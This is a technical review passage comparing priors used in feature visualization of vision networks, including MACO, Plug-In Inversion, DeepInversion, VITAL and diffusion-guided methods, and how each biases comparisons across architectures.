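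The Fourier search used ten transformations and MACO used only its crops and noise, so the scores compare the two methods as a whole. A separate experiment on FlexiViT removed MACO's components one after another.

| Search on FlexiViT | FID | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| MACO, no mask | 208 | 5.1 |
| MACO, no mask or crops | 299 | 8.2 |
| MACO, no mask, crops or noise | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with transformations | 259 | 3.2 |
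| Fourier without transformations | 313 | 12.4 |

With only fixed magnitudes, MACO has a slightly worse FID than the bare Fourier search. Most of the improvement comes from the crops, which account for 91 points. The fixed magnitudes may still matter, since MACO gained more from its crops and noise than the Fourier search gained from its transformations. However, the experiment doesn't include a Fourier search with MACO's crops, so it is unclear how much of MACO's overall advantage comes from the fixed magnitudes.

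The crops also favor images that repeat an object. If a crop covering a quarter of the image has to excite the unit wherever it falls, an image scores higher when the object appears all over the frame. A viewer might conclude that the unit responds to repeated patterns, even though it responds just as strongly to a single object.

The benchmark leaves out generators and other learned priors. Fel and colleagues reason that these priors force the pictures to look like natural images, so they would inevitably get better FID and plausibility scores, whatever the target network had learned. This is a sound reason not to rank generators by these scores, but it also applies, to a lesser degree, to MACO, which takes its magnitudes from ImageNet photographs and is then scored on how closely its pictures resemble them. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the spectrum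 of natural images to reveal something about the network, such as its reliance on a misleading cue, and would then score worse.

Their test with 174 people avoids this problem because it scored people's predictions about partly covered photographs, not the realism of the pictures. Pictures from the Fourier recipe did not help significantly compared with no pictures. MACO's pictures without the mask multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5, and those with the mask doubled them. A statistical model with the same benefit for VGG16, ResNet50 and the transformer fitted at least as well as one that let the benefit vary, but the difference was small, so this is weak evidence that MACO helps evenly across architectures.

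The units were all outputs for classes with names, such as "peacock" and "broccoli". Someone who recognized the class could have chosen the photograph in which the peacock was less covered without learning anything else about the network. The result therefore shows that MACO's pictures are more useful for identifying a class, but it doesn't extend to hidden units, which may have no name to recognize.

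### One set of augmentations for many architectures

In *Plug-In Inversion*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found that the best weights for penalties such as total variation differ greatly between architectures and training sets. To avoid this tuning, their method replaces the penalties with a fixed set of augmentations, which are random or staged changes to the image during the search. It visualizes only output units, by minimizing −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the target network assigns to the chosen class.

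Two of the augmentations control the layout. Zoom starts with a small image and enlarges it in stages, so that the overall structure forms before the details. Centering starts with a patch in the middle and adds fresh noise around it as it grows, which keeps the object from scattering to the edges. To produce an image 224 pixels wide, the search starts at 28 pixels. The first stage enlarges the image to 42 pixels and adds a border of noise to make 56. The seventh and last stage enlarges it to 210 and pads it to 224. Each stage runs for 400 steps with random jitter.

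The third augmentation, ColorShift, changes the colours at random:

ColorShift(x) = σx − μ

Each colour channel has its own σ and μ. The method draws μ between −1 and 1 and sets σ to e raised to a random power between −1 and 1, so σ ranges from about 0.37 to 2.72. At every step, it makes up to 32 recoloured copies and averages their losses, which Ghiasi and colleagues call ensembling.

Ghiasi and colleagues showed on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that ColorShift makes the penalties unnecessary. Without ColorShift, the pictures were noisy when the total-variation weight was small and blurred when it was large. With ColorShift, the weight made little difference, and the search worked even without the penalty. The researchers suspect that unnatural colours force the search to rely on meaningful content, because it can no longer raise the class score just by finding natural colours and textures.

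The drawback is that the colours in the finished picture provide little information about the network. Suppose one unit responds to red fruit and another to fruit of any colour. ColorShift changes red independently of green and blue, so the first unit's fruit often stops being red during the search, and averaging the unit's response over these changes favours shape over colour. The two units may end up with similar pictures. This bias arises without any photographs, and it disfavours any network that relies heavily on colour. Centering similarly biases layout towards a single object in the middle, even for a unit that responds to a scene filling the frame.

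Ghiasi and colleagues tuned their settings on one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, partly by looking at the pictures. They then applied the same settings to dozens of other networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLPs, which mix information between patches with fully connected layers instead of attention. They used fewer recoloured copies for large models such as transformers, which left less memory for them, but even one or two copies gave satisfactory pictures. The settings also worked on transformers adapted to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are datasets of tiny photographs. All the pictures contained recognizable content, but their quality varied. This is good evidence that a search can run on many architectures without retuning, but not that it portrays them equally well.

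The numerical tests cover only two targets, ViT B-32 and ResMLP 36. The baseline was DeepDream, which in this version is a search with jitter and penalties on total variation and pixel values. The tests measured how well other classifiers recognized one picture per class. The Inception score in the table is high when a classifier labels individual pictures with high confidence and the set covers many classes.

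| Target and method | Top guess correct | Correct class in top five | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT B-32, Plug-In Inversion | 77.0% | 89.5% | 28.2 |
| ViT B-32, DeepDream | 35.2% | 49.6% | 2.7 |
| ResMLP 36, Plug-In Inversion | 49.2% | 62.0% | 6.8 |
| ResMLP 36, DeepDream | 51.3% | 61.3% | 3.3 |

Compared with DeepDream, Plug-In Inversion more than doubled recognition for the transformer but made practically no difference on average for the MLP, ResMLP. Most classifiers did better on ResMLP with Plug-In Inversion, while a few did much better with DeepDream. A researcher who used DeepDream would conclude that the MLP is easier to visualize than the transformer, and one who used Plug-In Inversion would conclude the opposite.

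Identical settings thus did not bring equal gains. The reason could lie in either method, since different penalty weights might have improved DeepDream's pictures of the transformer. The settings were tuned on the ResNet-50, but there is no score for that network, so the test cannot show whether they favour it.

Plug-In Inversion also combines well with other priors. Ghiasi and colleagues used its pictures as the starting point for DeepInversion, which matches statistics stored in a network's batch-normalization layers. The resulting pictures of a ResNet-50 largely kept their layout and gained natural colours and textures. Those colours came from DeepInversion's prior, so they would be no better than the original ones as a guide to which colours an individual unit responds to most strongly.

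### Untrained generators

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky introduced the deep image prior in 2018. It uses a generator that has never been trained. The input h is fixed random noise, and the search changes the generator's weights θ instead of its input. Applied to activation maximization, it looks for the weights that maximize

a(G_θ(h))

The untrained generator is typically a convolutional network that starts from coarse grids and enlarges them. Even with random weights, such a network produces smooth, repeated structure more readily than static. A small step in the weights changes the image by approximately ε₁ J Jᵀ ∂a/∂x. This is the same expression as for a trained generator, but here J holds the derivatives of the pixels with respect to the weights. The untrained architecture therefore determines which changes the search amplifies.

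An untrained generator has not learned from any photographs, so it has no dataset bias of its own. Its filter width, upsampling method and number of layers still bias its output toward certain images. Its designers probably chose these features because they work well on ordinary photographs, so some influence from photographs may remain.

Untrained generator networks usually have more weights than the image has pixels, and they can reproduce almost any image, including static, if the search runs long enough. The prior comes from the order in which patterns appear during the search, so the number of steps determines its strength. If the gradient from one visualized network builds up static faster than the gradient from another, stopping both searches after the same number of steps will give one clean picture and one noisy picture.

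The convolutional design could also work better on convolutional targets than on transformers, but no published test appears to have compared the two. The closest evidence comes from the trojan experiment by Casper and colleagues, in which another untrained network, the CPPN, succeeded. That experiment targeted only a ResNet-50, so it doesn't show whether untrained generators work equally well on different architectures.

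### Adding up images of many sizes

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, get a similar ordering without any generator. They represent the picture as a sum of images of different sizes:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize₂₂₄(P_r) )

P_r is an image of r by r pixels, where r ranges from 1 to 224. The method enlarges every P_r to 224 by 224 pixels and adds them up. The tanh function then keeps the result between black and white. The search adjusts all the images at once.

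The gradient for one pixel of a coarse image is the sum of the gradients for all the full-size pixels it covers. This sum is large when those gradients have the same sign, but they mostly cancel when they alternate, as in static. A broad patch of light can also grow in nearly all the component images at once, while a pattern that changes from one pixel to the next can grow only in the largest few. Coarse structure therefore appears first, much as in the Fourier parameterization. Any image is still possible, since the full-size component alone can represent it.

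Fort and Whitaker used the method mainly on CLIP, whose networks turn images and captions into comparable lists of numbers. The method searches for an image whose numbers match those of a caption, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". The search runs for only 100 steps, with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise. The strength of the waves in the resulting pictures fell with frequency much as in natural images, although the method, unlike MACO, does not prescribe that strength.

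Some of the pictures' quality comes from other sources. Fort and Whitaker averaged the gradients of three CLIP networks, though they say that one is enough. They found that the shifts and noise were also necessary. For many pictures they added further captions with positive or negative weights, to discourage written words and overlapping images and to encourage polished lighting. These captions are also a prior, so a viewer can't tell whether dramatic light in a picture comes from the main caption or an added one.

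All three CLIP networks were transformers of the same size. Fort and Whitaker say that networks of other designs work similarly well, but they report no scores for them. They also found that some CLIP models gave particularly poor pictures for no obvious reason. Evidently, comparisons cannot assume that networks with the same training objective will give equal results. The poor models may have learned something different, or the same settings may have suited them less well, but the experiments did not test which explanation is correct.

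### Use and comparison since 2025

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) used MACO in *Back to the Baseline* to study attribution methods, which mark the pixels behind a classification. A common test of these methods replaces the marked pixels with a neutral filling and measures how far the class score falls. Picard and colleagues found that the choice of filling changed which method ranked best. They used MACO to generate a filling that leaves the network's second-to-last layer at zero, so that it removes information without making the input too unusual for the network. Because this filling depends on the network, any difference in how well MACO works across networks also affects the filling.

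Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, use MACO to explain classifications in words. They find the six units that contribute most to a prediction, synthesize one picture that activates all six, and match it to a written description. They also measured how well each picture preserved the original prediction. The scores below are for the top guess, and the best possible score is 1.

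| Classifier | Original units | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| ViT | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

MACO succeeded on ResNets and failed on transformers (middle column), but it worked well on the same transformers once the search targeted features from a sparse autoencoder (last column). This is evidence against a strong network bias, and it means the images MACO can produce are not the main obstacle.

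Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the difference to transformers mixing many features in each unit. The difference could also arise because six units account for a smaller share of the prediction in a transformer than in a ResNet. Under either explanation, changing what was visualized changed the ranking of the architectures, even though the prior stayed the same.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) contains the broadest recent comparison. It proposes a rival method that matches a picture's internal features to those of real photographs, and tests MACO and the Fourier recipe on five networks trained on ImageNet. The table shows how often the target network and a separate CLIP model recognized the intended class.

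| Target network | MACO: target | MACO: CLIP | Fourier: target | Fourier: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29% | 13% | 21% | 7% |
| ConvNeXt | 66% | 7% | 60% | 3% |
| DenseNet121 | 9% | 9% | 16% | 5% |
| ViT-L, 16-pixel patches | 44% | 4% | 25% | 2% |
| ViT-L, 32-pixel patches | 25% | 18% | 17% | 10% |

CLIP recognized more of MACO's pictures than of the Fourier pictures for every network, which agrees with the 2023 results. But it recognized no more than 18% of MACO's pictures, compared with 65% to 71% of real photographs. MACO's advantage in realism did not replicate, since the Fourier recipe had the better FID on three of the five networks.

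The two transformers differ mainly in patch size, yet CLIP recognized MACO's pictures of one more than four times as often as its pictures of the other. The rates for the convolutional networks fall in between. Any general claim that MACO works better or worse on transformers would therefore depend on which transformer a researcher chose.

The low scores from the target networks are surprising, because the search maximizes the unit that should score highest. In 2023, other classifiers had recognized 91% of the pictures MACO made from a ResNetV2. The two experiments used different ResNets and picture sizes, 512 pixels wide in 2023 and 224 in 2025. MACO's crops may also contribute, since the search maximizes the response to part of the picture, while the test uses the whole picture. Görgün and colleagues also describe highly repetitive patterns in MACO's pictures, which a search over small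 crops would be expected to produce.

Their own method did much better, with CLIP recognizing 56% to 68% of its pictures. In a study with 58 people, its pictures were also easier to name. But the method starts from photographs of the class it is meant to depict, so some of the recognizable content may come from them rather than from the unit. The results are therefore better evidence of how MACO compares with the Fourier recipe than of which of the three methods is most faithful.

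Other recent work on large vision models avoids synthesizing images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces how features combine inside three models (a standard vision transformer, DINOv2 and CLIP), for example how detectors for lines at different angles form a curve detector. It shows the photographs and patches that activate each feature most. These illustrations depend on the photo collection, but not on whether a method of searching for images works better on one model than on the others.

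Nobody appears to have compared MACO, Plug-In Inversion, the deep image prior and multi-resolution optimization on the same current models. Görgün and colleagues leave CLIP's transformers to future work, while Fort and Whitaker focus on CLIP and report no scores that can be compared with MACO's. Plug-In Inversion's numerical results date from 2022 and cover two networks. The claim that one of these priors works equally well on all architectures has therefore not been tested on the largest vision models now in use.

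## Learned priors meant to serve more than one network

The CaffeNet-based generator produces coherent objects, but it was trained on codes from one network and photographs from one dataset. Methods without a trained generator avoid this dependence, though other networks and people often fail to recognize their images. Researchers have since tried to make learned priors less dependent on a single network without weakening them. They can use a large image generator that has no connection to the target network, build the prior from statistics of the target's own features, or train a new generator of the same design for each network.

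### How guidance steers a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Each training example mixes a photograph x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The step number t sets the mixture of photograph and noise. At low t, ᾱ_t is close to 1 and the mixture is mostly photograph, while at high t it is almost all noise. A network ε_θ(x_t, t) learns to predict the noise. To generate a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

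The prediction also serves as a prior, because moving against the predicted noise leads toward more probable images:

∂log p(x_t)/∂x_t ≈ −ε_θ(x_t, t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)

Guidance adds a gradient from the target network. With weight s, the sampler replaces the predicted noise with

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − s · √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∂log p(y|x_t)/∂x_t

This closely resembles the three-term rule of Nguyen and colleagues, with the diffusion model in place of their autoencoder. The guiding function, often called an energy, can be something other than a class probability. *Semantix* (2025), for example, describes an energy for transferring style from one picture to another and applies its gradient at every sampling step. For feature visualization, the natural choice is the unit's activation.

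One obstacle is that the target network has learned from clean images and the sampler works on noisy ones. When ᾱ_t is 0.01, the photograph has a tenth of its original strength and the noise has 99.5%. Retraining the target on noisy images would solve this, but the pictures would then describe the retrained network. A common alternative is to give the target an estimate of the clean image at each step:

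x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t))/√ᾱ_t

Early in denoising, many different images could lie beneath the noise, so the estimate is close to a blurred average of them. The picture's layout forms during these steps, so guidance from a network whose units respond poorly to blurred images is weak or misleading when it affects layout. The method can therefore favor some target networks over others, even if the diffusion model is unrelated to any of them.

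### Searching through Stable Diffusion

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, avoid unfinished images altogether. They use Stable Diffusion, which draws pictures from text prompts and runs the diffusion in the compressed space of an autoencoder. At each step it predicts the noise once with the prompt's encoding c and once with the encoding ∅ of an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference:

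ε̂ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + ω · [ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)]

Here z_t is the compressed image and ω is usually greater than 1. DiG-IN leaves the model's weights alone and searches over its inputs, namely the starting noise z_T and the two encodings, for those that maximize

a(D(z₀(z_T, c, ∅)))

where z₀ is the result of the entire sampling process and D is the decoder that turns it into pixels. The gradient runs back through the target network, the decoder and every sampling step. This takes more memory and computation than ordinary guidance, but the target only ever processes finished pictures. The idea is the same as in DGN-AM, with a far more capable generator.

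To visualize a neuron, Augustin and colleagues start from a text prompt for the object that activates it most. This gives the search a realistic starting image and a useful gradient, but it also determines much of what the viewer will see. If a neuron responds to strongly curved edges, and flamingos happen to activate it more than any other object on the list, the search will start with a flamingo and probably end with one. The invented numbers below illustrate what other starting prompts could add.

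| Starting prompt | Activation at the start | Activation at the end | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| flamingo | 6 | 14 | the neck bends further |
| teapot | 4 | 14 | the handle and spout become rounder |
| brick wall | 1 | 13 | an arch appears |

All three rows together suggest that the neuron responds to the curve, whereas a viewer who saw only the first might report a flamingo detector. Comparing the start and end of a single search also helps, because the flamingo was already in the starting image and the optimization only strengthened the bend. The result also depends on the list of candidate objects. If a neuron responds to a texture without a common name, the search will start from some object that has that texture, and the object may remain in the final image. *DEXTER* (2025) depends even more on language, because it searches for the words of the prompt.

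The same framework can look for images on which two classifiers, f and g, disagree. The search maximizes the difference between the probabilities that they assign to a class k:

p_f(k|x) − p_g(k|x)

Augustin and colleagues used this method to confirm that adversarially trained classifiers rely more on shape, and to find systematic errors in classifiers built from CLIP without further training. A researcher can then look for photographs that cause the same errors. As with the images in *Controversial stimuli*, the classifiers do disagree on each image found, whatever the prior, but the prior limits which disagreements the search finds.

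For most targets, this prior removes the bias that comes from using one classifier's features as the generator's code. But it is not completely unrelated to every target. Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with a text encoder from CLIP, and its autoencoder was trained partly with a loss based on a classifier's features, much like the comparator in the CaffeNet generator. A comparison between CLIP and another network is therefore not entirely neutral.

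The prior brings in the content and style of a huge collection of captioned web images. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits Stable Diffusion's limitations. More of these limitations will affect a network trained on microscope slides than one trained on holiday photographs.

### A test on a second model of the same neurons

It is easier to test whether a learned prior helps with more than one network when two networks are meant to describe the same thing. *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, 2023) used two networks that predict how neurons in area V4 of the macaque visual cortex respond to images. One combined convolutional layers fitted to the recordings with an "attention readout", which learns which part of the image each neuron responds to. The other was built on a ResNet trained on a different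 task.

Their method uses the predicted response of one neuron to guide a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, without retraining it. They made images with one of the two architectures and measured the response that the other predicted for the same neuron. An image that exploits a quirk of the first network should produce a weak predicted response in the second, because the neuron is the only thing the two have in common by design.

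The images from guided diffusion transferred to the other architecture better than those from gradient ascent. They excited the network they were made with about as much as the gradient ascent images did, and took 4.7 times less computing time. Transfer is better evidence than visual appeal because an attractive picture may excite only one network. A response in both networks suggests that the image contains something that excites the neuron itself.

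The test doesn't rule out that images close to photographs carry over better simply because both networks predict responses to photographs more reliably, whatever the neuron prefers. One could check this by measuring how strongly each image excites other neurons in the second network. If the image made for one neuron excited the others just as much, the gain would come from general realism. The test also used only models, so it doesn't show whether the images would excite the monkey's own neurons more.

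The result does not directly apply to comparing a ResNet and a vision transformer trained as classifiers. Their hidden units have no neuron in common, and an image that activates a unit in one network but none in the other may reflect a real difference between them.

### Statistics stored in the target network

DeepInversion (Yin et al., 2020) takes its prior from the target network itself, so it needs no separate generator. Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalization layers. During training, these layers rescale each channel using its mean and variance over the current batch of images, and they keep running averages of both. These averages remain in the trained network and summarize its feature activations on the training images.

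DeepInversion searches for images that the network assigns to a chosen class and whose features match that record. As Ghiasi and colleagues set it out, the additional penalty is

R_feat(x) = Σ_k ( ‖μ_k(x) − μ̂_k‖ + ‖σ²_k(x) − σ̂²_k‖ )

where μ_k(x) and σ²_k(x) are the means and variances of the features in layer k for the current batch of synthesized images, and μ̂_k and σ̂²_k are the stored values. The method also penalizes total variation and large pixel values.

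Making the pictures in batches is essential. Suppose that a channel responds to green and has a stored mean of 1, and that a good picture of a green pepper should give it a mean of 5. On its own, the picture is penalized for being green. In a batch of 64, it can keep its mean of 5 if the other 63 pictures average about 0.94, which brings the batch mean to 1. When Görgün and colleagues tested the effect of batch size on a ResNet50, a separate CLIP model recognized the intended class in 30% of the pictures made in batches of 64, but in only 5% of those made one at a time. The drawback is that pictures in a batch influence each other, so if the batch mixes classes, the pepper's appearance depends in part on the other classes.

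This prior is attractive for comparing networks because it follows each network's training data without requiring access to the images. A network trained on X-rays stores the statistics of X-rays, so its prior avoids the mismatch that arises when an ImageNet generator is used to visualize an X-ray network. But the prior then differs between networks, so a difference between their pictures could come from the chosen units or from the stored averages, which describe the whole training set.

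The penalty also has a different strength in each architecture. A ResNet-50 has 53 batch-normalization layers and a DenseNet-121 has 121, so the sum has more than twice as many terms for the DenseNet, and the penalty's weight has to be tuned separately for each network. In experiments by Görgün and colleagues, CLIP recognized 30% of the ResNet-50's pictures but only 10% of the DenseNet-121's. Each network classified 100% of its own pictures correctly, so the target network's accuracy did not reveal this difference.

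DeepInversion can't be used on networks that store no averages for it to match. Vision transformers usually store none because they normalize each image separately, and the same is true of the MLP-based classifiers and some convolutional networks. This form of DeepInversion also generates images only of classes, so it can't show what a hidden unit responds to most strongly. It therefore can't be used to compare convolutional networks with transformers, the comparison that most needs a fair prior.

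### Matching the features of real images

VITAL (Görgün et al., 2025) extends the idea to networks without stored statistics by passing real images through the target network and recording their features. It also matches the whole distribution of each channel's activations, whereas DeepInversion matches only the mean and variance.

The comparison works by sorting. Take a channel with four positions. In the synthesized image its activations are 3, 0, 7 and 1, and in the reference images the sorted activations average 0, 0, 1 and 6. Sorting the synthesized values gives 0, 1, 3 and 7. The squared differences, rank by rank, are 0, 1, 4 and 1, so the loss is their mean, 1.5. The gradient then pulls the 7 toward 6, the 3 toward 1 and the 1 toward 0, each at its own place in the image. A picture that repeats a dog's eye twenty times gives the eye channel far too many high values, and the loss penalizes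 it. The full objective adds this loss over several layers, plus small penalties on total variation and pixel size:

L = Σ_l L_sort(l) + α_TV · R_TV(x) + α₂ · ‖x‖

Sorting discards the positions of the values, so it does not fully determine how the parts of an image are arranged. Görgün and colleagues report poor results on complex scenes, such as those with ambulances, and a generated image of a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure.

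For an output unit, VITAL uses 50 random photographs of the class as reference images. For a hidden unit, it cuts training photographs into patches and uses those that excite the unit most. It then weights each feature by its relevance to the unit, using layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a unit's activation back through the layers and divides it among the features that contributed. If grass appears behind most of the birds that excite a beak detector, the grass features are active but contribute little, so they should not appear in the visualization.

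The standard objective for an output unit contains neither relevance weights nor the unit's activation. It depends on the unit only through the name of its class. If someone swapped the final connections of "bell pepper" and "ambulance" in a classifier, activation maximization would show the swap, but VITAL would still draw a pepper for "bell pepper", because the photographs and the features beneath the output would be unchanged. Its class pictures show how the network represents photographs of a class, which is useful to know but different from what the output unit responds to most. For hidden units, the choice of patches and the relevance weights do tie the picture to the unit.

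Görgün and colleagues showed how much the photographs matter by contaminating the reference set for a ResNet50 with images from other classes.

| Images from other classes | Target network correct | CLIP correct |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

The pictures became steadily harder to recognize even though the network under study did not change. When the researchers picked reference images without regard to class or activation, the pictures became incoherent. The target network's own accuracy stayed near 100% throughout, so experimenters cannot use it to detect a poor choice of references. The size of the reference set matters less. CLIP recognized 58% of the pictures with 5 reference images, 67% with 50 and 66% with 100. Photographs from the test set worked nearly as well as training photographs, at 62%.

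VITAL ran on all five architectures in the study, including two vision transformers, and the rate at which CLIP recognized its images varied proportionally less between architectures than it did for the other methods. For Plug-In Inversion, one of those methods, the rate ranged from 2% for ConvNeXt to 38% for one of the transformers. Two factors unrelated to the networks could explain VITAL's more even results. All its images derive from the same photographs, and the researchers set the layer weights separately for each architecture. The last block counts 100 times as much as the others in DenseNet121, the first block 10 times as much in ConvNeXt, and the last block a tenth as much in the transformer with 32-pixel patches. Those settings may be sensible, but tuning the method separately for each network can itself make the results look even.

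Hidden units offer a more direct check. For 90 of them in a ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared the activations from synthesized pictures with those from the 50 photographs that excite each unit most. The chance that a random synthesized picture excited a unit more than a random one of those photographs was 56% for VITAL, 31% for the Fourier recipe and 26% for MACO. VITAL never maximizes activation, while the other two do, so its lead reflects how those searches performed on whole pictures as much as it reflects VITAL itself.

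People's results were closer. In one study, 42 participants judged how covering part of an image affects a unit. The share of correct answers was as follows.

| Pictures shown | Output units | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not available |
| MACO | 93% | 89% |
| Fourier | 90% | 87% |

The study covered four classes and nine hidden units of one ResNet50, so it provides no evidence about other architectures. In one part of the larger study, with 58 people, participants judged how well a hidden unit's picture matched the real images that activate it. VITAL's advantage there is hard to interpret, because the method matches the features of such images.

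VITAL thus needs neither an outside generator nor its encoder, and it adapts to whatever data the researcher supplies. But the reference photographs become part of the prior, including whatever usually appears alongside the object in them.

### A new diffusion model for each network

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, trained a separate diffusion model to turn each kind of representation h = f(x), the list of numbers a network computes from an image x, back into pictures. The models all share one design, in which a fully connected layer reduces h to 512 numbers that adjust the normalization layers throughout the diffusion model. The target network stays fixed and sampling uses no gradients from it, so it doesn't have to be retrained on noisy images, which would have taken a great deal of computation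 for these networks.

The CaffeNet generator returns one image for each code, while a diffusion model returns a different image for each random start. Bordes and colleagues use this variation to infer what the representation h contains. Features that all the samples share are probably encoded in h, and those that vary probably are not.

Most of the target networks were self-supervised, meaning that they learned without labels by giving similar representations to altered copies of the same photograph, such as crops and recoloured versions. During training, a small extra network called a projector sits on top of the main one, and researchers usually discard it afterwards. The samples suggested that the main network still registers the alterations, although one would expect its training to make it ignore them. The size of the object and the colours of the background stayed much the same across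 samples from the main network, and varied freely only in samples from the projector's output. A network trained with labels kept less of the background than the self-supervised ones did.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the generator also supports the first finding. Simple classifiers trained on the main network's representation were roughly 10 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the projector's output, which fits the idea that the projector discards information.

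Bordes and colleagues also checked that the samples had the intended representation. They computed each sample's representation and looked for its nearest neighbour among the representations of real validation images. The photograph that had supplied h came first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.00 for the network DINO and 1.01 for the network SwAV. The test doesn't show that the samples cover all the images with that representation, and the interpretation of shared and varying features depends on such coverage.

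A diffusion model that has learned its task well draws from

p(x|h) ∝ p(x) · p(h|x)

The second factor restricts the samples to images whose representation is close to h. The first factor comes from ImageNet, so all the samples can share a background that isn't encoded in h, like the grass under the lawn mower. Using a separate generator for each network removes the advantage of the network that served as encoder, but it doesn't change the dataset bias.

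A generator's training also affects what its samples reveal about a representation. Bordes and colleagues contrast their model with IC-GAN, an image generator that also takes a representation as input. IC-GAN learns to generate up to 50 neighbours of each training image as well as the image itself. Its samples therefore vary more, and a viewer who used them to judge what the representation contains would underestimate it.

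The approach shows which images share a given representation, whereas activation maximization looks for a unit's preferred input, which may have a representation that no photograph produces. To study a single unit with this approach, one could take the photographs that excite it most, sample images from their representations and look for what the samples share. The result would depend on the choice of photographs.

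### Equal treatment, cost and chance

Of these approaches, giving each network its own generator comes closest to treating networks equally, but the same generator design may not suit every network equally well. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers and a standard base-size vision transformer produces 768, so reducing both to 512 compresses the first by a factor of 4 and the second by a factor of only 1.5. Each generator also comes from a single training run, and retraining the same design with a different random seed gives a somewhat different generator, which adds chance differences to the comparison.

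Suppose that viewers recognize 70% of one network's pictures and 62% of another's, and that retraining a generator shifts such a score by a standard deviation of σ = 4 points. With n generators for each network, chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of

σ · √(2/n)

For n = 1 this is 5.7 points, so a gap of 8 points is weak evidence. For n = 4 it falls to 2.8 points and the gap becomes fairly convincing, but the experimenter has to train eight diffusion models. A generator shared by both networks is also subject to random effects of training, but those that affect both networks equally cancel out of the difference.

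| Prior | Bias that it reduces | Bias that it brings in or leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad diffusion model | favours no target by using its features as the code | content and style of its training images, starting prompt | long search for each picture |
| Statistics of the target's features | outside generator, mismatch with the target's training data | strength varies with architecture, choice of reference images | tuning for each network |
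| New generator for each network | advantage of the network that served as encoder | generator's training images, chance differences between runs | training for each network |

The running times differ less than the table may suggest. Görgün and colleagues needed about 40 seconds to make a VITAL image of a class and two to three minutes for a hidden unit, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO and one to three minutes for DeepInversion. The methods differ more in the training they require. Someone who wants to compare thirty classifiers can run a shared diffusion model or VITAL on all of them, but most laboratories could not train a separate diffusion model for each classifier, let alone several.

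For two networks with different architectures but the same training data, a shared diffusion model seems the better starting point, since its dataset bias is at least the same for both. That reason no longer applies when the training data differ, as with photographs and X-rays, and a prior learned from each network's own data is more useful. Separate generators make most sense for a few networks that are important enough to justify the extra training.

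### Can anyone separate the prior from the network?

Fel and colleagues reject strong learned priors. They argue that a generative prior gives readable pictures even for large networks, but makes it impossible to tell the generator's contribution from the target network's. Görgün and colleagues call the same problem a key drawback, but see diffusion models as a promising route to photorealism once further research finds ways to keep the generator's artifacts out of the result.

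Users of learned priors have defended them mostly with measurements. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues point to the responses of a second architecture, and Bordes and colleagues to representations that match almost perfectly. These measurements establish that the finished image has the intended effect on a network, but not which parts of the image produce it. For example, a flamingo with a strongly curved neck excites curve neurons in many models, even though its pink feathers contribute nothing to the response.

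The objection is right about a single picture, but an experimenter can learn more by comparing several. With the guidance weight set to zero, the diffusion model draws its own picture from the same starting noise. The experimenter can then raise the weight and see what changes, or keep the noise and swap the target network. Such comparisons belong with the tests that vary the network or the prior alone, and diffusion models make them easy to run. They still can't completely separate the network's contribution from the prior's. If a unit responds only to spots and the diffusion model supplies a leopard to carry them, the leopard appears when the guidance is switched on, even though only its spots activate the unit.

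The objection also applies, to a lesser degree, to VITAL's reference photographs and MACO's average spectrum, though a researcher can vary these more easily, for example by exchanging 50 photographs in minutes.

### When the target is itself a diffusion model

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualized features inside Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model, so the target could supply its own prior. They first amplified the chosen feature while the model was generating an image, a technique known as steering. They then used that image as the starting point for a search that maximized the feature's activation. They used no outside generator or reference photograph.

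A feature may be active early in the model's drawing process, late, or both, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski made a separate picture for each of up to three steps at which it was most often active. They searched in the model's compressed image space because passing the gradient through the decoder took about ten times as long. They also penalized compressed values beyond ±3, because the decoder has rarely processed such values and otherwise turned them into glaring colours.

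Steering shows what a feature causes the model to draw, while the search is meant to show what activates the feature. Starting the search from an image the model produced under steering could confuse the two, because the result might merely repeat the starting image. For one sparse autoencoder feature, steering gave mostly plain grey-blue images, but the search produced a clear human figure at two of the three steps examined. The figure is very unlikely to have come from the starting image, and dataset images that activated the feature also contained people. At the third step, the search produced a plain image much like the starting one, with an activation of only 1.8, compared with 6.7 for the strongest result.

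The synthesized image for another feature showed coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. The dataset images that activated this feature had no object or texture in common, only a composition along the same diagonal. The synthesized image helped the researchers notice this pattern, which is easy to miss in the dataset images alone.

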